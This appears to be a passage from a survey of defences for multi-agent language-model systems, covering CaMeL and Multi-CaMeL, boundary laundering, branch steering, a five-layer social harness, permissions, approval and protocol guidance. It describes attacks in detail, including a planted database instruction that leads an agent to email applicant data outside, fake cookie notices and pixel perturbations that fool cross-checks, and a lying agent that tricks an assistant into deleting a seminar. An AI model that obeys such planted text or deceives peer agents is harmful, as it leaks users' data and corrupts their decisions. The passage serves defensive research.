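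Whether silencing lone dissenters is worthwhile depends on how often they are adversaries and how often they are honest agents who are correct. Suppose that, in 1,000 decisions, an adversary holds out alone 20 times and a correct honest agent does so 30 times, and that each wins over the team half the time. Silencing every lone dissenter would prevent 10 wrong decisions and cause 15. If an adversary held out alone 40 times instead, it would prevent 20 and still cause 15. Developers therefore need to know how a defence treats honest dissenters, but the evaluations of INFA-Guard, STAR and AcMAS report no separate results for them.

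When one agent disagrees with the rest, asking it for evidence that another agent can check is safer than silencing it. An honest agent that has seen a program fail a test can point to the result in the log, and any reviewer with access to the log can confirm it. An adversary that calls a sound program faulty has no such result to point to, unless it can also change the log.

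## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

Every detector misses some misleading messages, and making it stricter blocks more messages from honest agents. Designers can instead assume that some agent will be misled, and limit what it can do. A reviewer that wrongly believes a program is safe does less harm if it can only recommend approval than if it can ship the program itself.

### Separating instructions from data

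CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection in a single agent. It divides the agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a Python program that lists every action, with alternatives for different cases. It never sees what the tools return.
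2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, such as an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before a tool call, it can check that record against a security policy and, for example, refuse to send private data to an outsider.

If an email contains an instruction to forward all the user's files, only the quarantined model reads the email, and that model cannot forward anything. The email can make a summary inaccurate but cannot add an action to the plan. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

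Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that a team can lose this property even when every agent runs CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither that agent's planning model nor the orchestrator's received the instruction, so their plans did not change. But the orchestrator wrote the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

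Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that the problem is general. An agent with a tool that returns untrusted text can write that text into a request to another agent. If it can only answer requests, it returns the text to the agent that called it, which can write it into the next request. As long as the agents are flexible enough to combine their tools in these ways, some user's request will let untrusted text shape another agent's plan.

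Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message, which contains only instructions. The data goes into the variables, which the planning model can refer to by name but cannot read. For example, an orchestrator might tell another agent to send some feedback to a recipient, and put the feedback itself in a variable. The interpreter rejects any request whose message depends on a tool's output, so the separation does not rely on the orchestrator's judgement. Multi-CaMeL also sends a record of where each value came from along with the value.

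### What Multi-CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools of an earlier prompt-injection benchmark among two to four specialist agents and adds an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacks in each condition. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
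| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, but CaMeL on each agent stopped all but about nine of 4,745. The attacks come from a benchmark for single agents, so the results probably understate how often attacks on the boundary between agents would succeed. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so the benchmark shows no benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, which adapt to the target, have worked on every frontier model in a large public competition. The case for using Multi-CaMeL with the strongest models therefore rests more on its guarantee than on these results.

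On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average losses were 13.4 points from CaMeL and a further 0.85 from Multi-CaMeL.

Most failures occurred because the planning model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. For example, when a specialist could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the plan continued unchanged.

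The guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one superior and trusts it completely. A misleading coder that reports to an orchestrator can supply only data, but a misleading orchestrator could put any instruction in the message. The guarantee also doesn't cover two people's assistants that message each other as equals. The current interpreter can also wrongly label a value as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it, such as when a program chooses between two ready-made messages based on a web page's content.

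### A permitted but wrong meeting

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data leaves a gap, because a false fact can corrupt a decision without changing which actions the plan allows. Suppose a professor asks an assistant that runs CaMeL to arrange half an hour with a student, Dana, this week. The planning model writes this plan:

1. Read the professor's calendar and ask Dana's agent when Dana is free.
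2. If a free time suits both, book it.
3. If not, look for a time that suits Dana when another event on the professor's calendar is no longer taking place, and book that.
4. Otherwise, ask the professor.

Dana's agent falsely replies that Dana can come only on Thursday at ten, and that the organiser has cancelled the seminar on the professor's calendar at that time. Dana is free all week and the seminar is going ahead. The quarantined model accurately reports what the reply says, so the interpreter follows step 3. The assistant changes only the permitted calendar, invites only the permitted person and follows the plan, but it books the meeting at the same time as the seminar.

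A security policy could stop the lie about the cancellation. The interpreter records that this news came from Dana's agent, and a policy could require such news to come from the seminar's organiser. The lie about Dana's availability is harder to stop, because Dana's agent is the proper source for that information. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without security policies, so their results don't show how well such policies would work.

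In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack branch steering. They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. If an agent's plan includes closing any cookie notice before reading a web page, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plans they studied averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in the benchmark that MultiAgentDojo extends. More branches let a plan cover more situations, but they also give an attacker more permitted paths to choose from.

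Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking what the agent sees by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code or by asking a second model. They also designed an attack on each method. To get past the code comparison, the attacker puts the fake notice into the page's code. To get past the second model, the attacker makes tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels so that the first model gives an answer that looks legitimate. Cross-checking therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds that checking each request separately neither establishes that a condition in the plan is true nor limits how often an agent repeats a permitted action.

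Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define the missing property, which they call judgment integrity:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data the agent has to read, and J is the agent's decision. The symbol δ is added text that should not affect the decision, such as a sentence in a scientific paper that calls the paper the best in its field. An agent has judgment integrity if adding such text never changes its decision. Qu and colleagues conclude that CaMeL does not provide this, because a flattering sentence can bias a review without causing any unauthorised action.

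The condition works better against flattery than against false facts. Even a careful reasoner with only the messages might change its answer after reading a false message that the organiser had cancelled the seminar. An agent could therefore meet the condition and still book the wrong meeting. To avoid this, it needs information from outside the conversation, such as who may cancel a seminar and how to reach them.

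### The five layers of the social harness

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness" to supply this kind of information, software that stands between an agent and agents with other principals. They proposed it after false cancellations and invented excuses defeated the agents in their scheduling tests. The harness has five layers, each relying on the ones below it.

| Layer | What it provides | Failures it addresses | Purpose |
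|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable identity | Signed messages that name the agent and its principal | Impersonation and Sybil agents | Prevent |
| 2. Ordered communication | Group messages that arrive complete and in the same order for everyone | Telling different peers different things; replies that cross | Prevent |
| 3. Personal firewall | Checks on each message against the principal's policies and the sender's authority | False claims, threats and improper requests | Detect |
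| 4. Shared norms | Rules on who may speak next, about what, and when a task is finished | Stalling and endless exchanges | Detect |
| 5. Institutions | Signed records, monitoring and penalties | Collusion, and lies that only later events expose | Investigate |

In the seminar example, the firewall would detect that Dana's agent had no authority to announce a cancellation. It would process the message in a separate, quarantined model, much as CaMeL does. A rule in the fourth layer could set how many people must attend a staff meeting and who may postpone it, which would give a stalling agent less to exploit. Neither layer can verify whether Dana is really busy, but if Dana's agent lied about that, the signed record in the fifth layer would let someone prove later what it had said.

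Chugh and colleagues have tested only part of the second layer, along with a related change to how agents remember conversations. When the professor's agent kept a separate memory of each conversation, it could not combine the assistants' replies, and in the mixed-model configuration with seven assistants it never booked the staff meeting. Using a single memory for all its conversations raised the success rate to 90%.

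Moving the discussion to a group channel then cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 for the GPT-5.4 agents and 3 to 10 for the mixed models. However, the mixed models tended to book the meeting slightly less often, because several agents replied at the same time without taking account of each other's messages. Chugh and colleagues suggest that agents should agree on the next speaker before anyone writes, but they have not tried this.

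These results concern honest agents that coordinate badly. The group channel did not protect them from an agent that made excuses, and no experiment has yet tested the identity, firewall, norms or institution layers. The overhead is also unknown. Taking turns slows every discussion, the firewall runs a language model on every message, and someone has to write the rules for each kind of task. If the turn system is badly designed, a stalling agent could hold up everyone by refusing to end its turn.

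### What individual safeguards stop and miss

Developers can use parts of the harness without building all of it. One part is verified identity, in which a signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit. If each identity also names the agent's principal, a target can see that three auditors who vouch for each other have the same principal.

A signature does not show whether the message is true or, as in the attack on the Google repository, whose idea it was. Identity checks also take work to maintain across organisations. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, each agent usually needs a separate registration with each partner. A company with ten agents and 20 partners would need 200 registrations.

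Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. In one of Chugh and colleagues' successful attacks, the professor's agent believed a false cancellation, deleted the existing commitment and booked the new meeting in its place. If the agent had been able to add events but not delete them, the professor would have seen two overlapping events and could have resolved the conflict. But the agent would also have to ask the professor about every genuine change.

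An agent with limited permissions can still misuse the ones it has. For example, an agent that is allowed to say when its principal is free can reveal a whole week's availability, one day at a time. Permissions also tend to outlast the tasks they were granted for, so a system should check them at each request and not just when the agent starts.

The most direct defence against a false claim is to check it at its source. The professor's agent would ask the seminar's organiser whether the seminar was still on. It has to get the organiser's address from the original invitation or a trusted directory, because an attacker can supply false references, as in the Sybil attack that Microsoft Research tested. In Wang and Mannby's simulation, access to the original source eliminated errors that strong models otherwise repeated almost every time. Checking takes an extra message and some time, and the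 organiser learns that someone wants the slot. It doesn't help when the lying agent is the only source, as with Dana's availability.

Provenance logs, which trace each claim to its source, can stop an attack only if a program checks them before acting, as CaMeL's interpreter does. Otherwise they help investigators afterwards, for example to find an attacker who worked through an intermediary. Even a log that nobody can secretly alter, such as a blockchain, cannot establish whether the recorded information is true, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. Logs also grow quickly, and they collect private conversations in one place, which makes them a target for theft.

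Forwarding limits restrict how far a message, such as the relay game on Microsoft's platform, can travel. If each agent may forward a message to two others and the message may make only three hops, it can reach at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 agents. With ten recipients per agent, the same three hops could reach 1,110, so a system needs to limit both recipients and hops.

The messaging software has to count the hops, since an agent that has accepted malicious instructions might reset the counter. Even then, an agent that rewrites a request in its own words may start a new count, unless the software links messages that belong to the same task. A strict limit also blocks legitimate tasks that pass through many specialist agents, and it doesn't stop an agent from lying directly to its target.

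When an agent behaves suspiciously, the system can quarantine it by stopping it from acting or contacting others until someone has investigated. Quarantine limits further damage but does not correct agents that the suspect has already misled. If a popular complaint could trigger quarantine, an attacker could also remove an honest agent with a false accusation like the one on Microsoft's platform. A false alarm does less harm if the suspected agent can still read and answer questions but cannot spend money or change records.

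Human approval can stop a harmful action at the last step if the person knows something the agent doesn't. A professor asked to approve a meeting in place of the seminar may know that the seminar is going ahead. If the request mentions only a meeting with Dana on Thursday at ten, the professor has less reason to object. AGNTCY therefore recommends showing the approver both the original goal and the specific action. It also helps to show which facts the action depends on and who supplied them.

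People have limited time to approve an agent's actions. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, its principal spends 100 minutes a day approving them. If only one action in 20 needs approval, that falls to five minutes. Requiring approval only for expensive or hard-to-reverse actions therefore makes careful review more likely, although a series of small actions that don't need approval can still add up to a large loss.

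### What protocols and official guidance require

Agents from different developers need a common protocol to exchange messages. Agent2Agent (A2A), one of the main protocols, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. As AGNTCY describes it, A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation but lets each agent's developer decide what the check should allow. An agent can publish a card that describes its abilities, with an optional signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that a valid signature shows who issued the card but does not prove that the agent is safe or reliable.

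A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. The request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. But A2A does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A working draft says only that pausing does not itself grant permission, and that one approval does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

Least privilege is also harder to enforce because an A2A request has no field that names the operation it asks for. The receiving agent has to work this out from ordinary text, and a separate program that enforces permissions cannot tell a request to read a log from a request to restart a service without interpreting that text too. AGNTCY proposes adding such a field through an extension, with the rule that it may narrow a sender's permissions but never widen them. Nobody has yet registered such an extension, and AGNTCY's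 own tools do not yet issue permissions tied to a single task.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, makes authorisation optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes human oversight of tool calls as recommended. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that MCP cannot itself enforce consent, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) found poor approval procedures and limited audit logs in developers' use of it. A developer can therefore comply with MCP and still have almost none of the safeguards described here. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) states that ordinary security measures such as authentication remain necessary but do not adequately address the new risks from agents.

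Official guidance goes much further than the protocols, although it recommends safeguards without measuring how well they work. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers most of the safeguards above:

- Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and prove its identity in every exchange. The system should refuse any agent that is missing from a trusted registry.
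- Permissions should extend no further than the approved task requires, and unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce them.
- Logs should cover all exchanges between agents, and agents should not be able to alter them. Agents should also show where the main parts of an answer came from.
- When one agent delegates authority to another, the permission should expire, and the system should record who granted it.

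The expiry rule limits how long borrowed authority lasts, but it does not limit forwarding, so a message can spread to many agents before any permission expires.

The guidance recommends that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a human approve it as well when they are high. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they share a model, read the same false report or include several identities run by one party. It is stronger if the system chooses the approving agents and each checks the original evidence separately. For now, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information.
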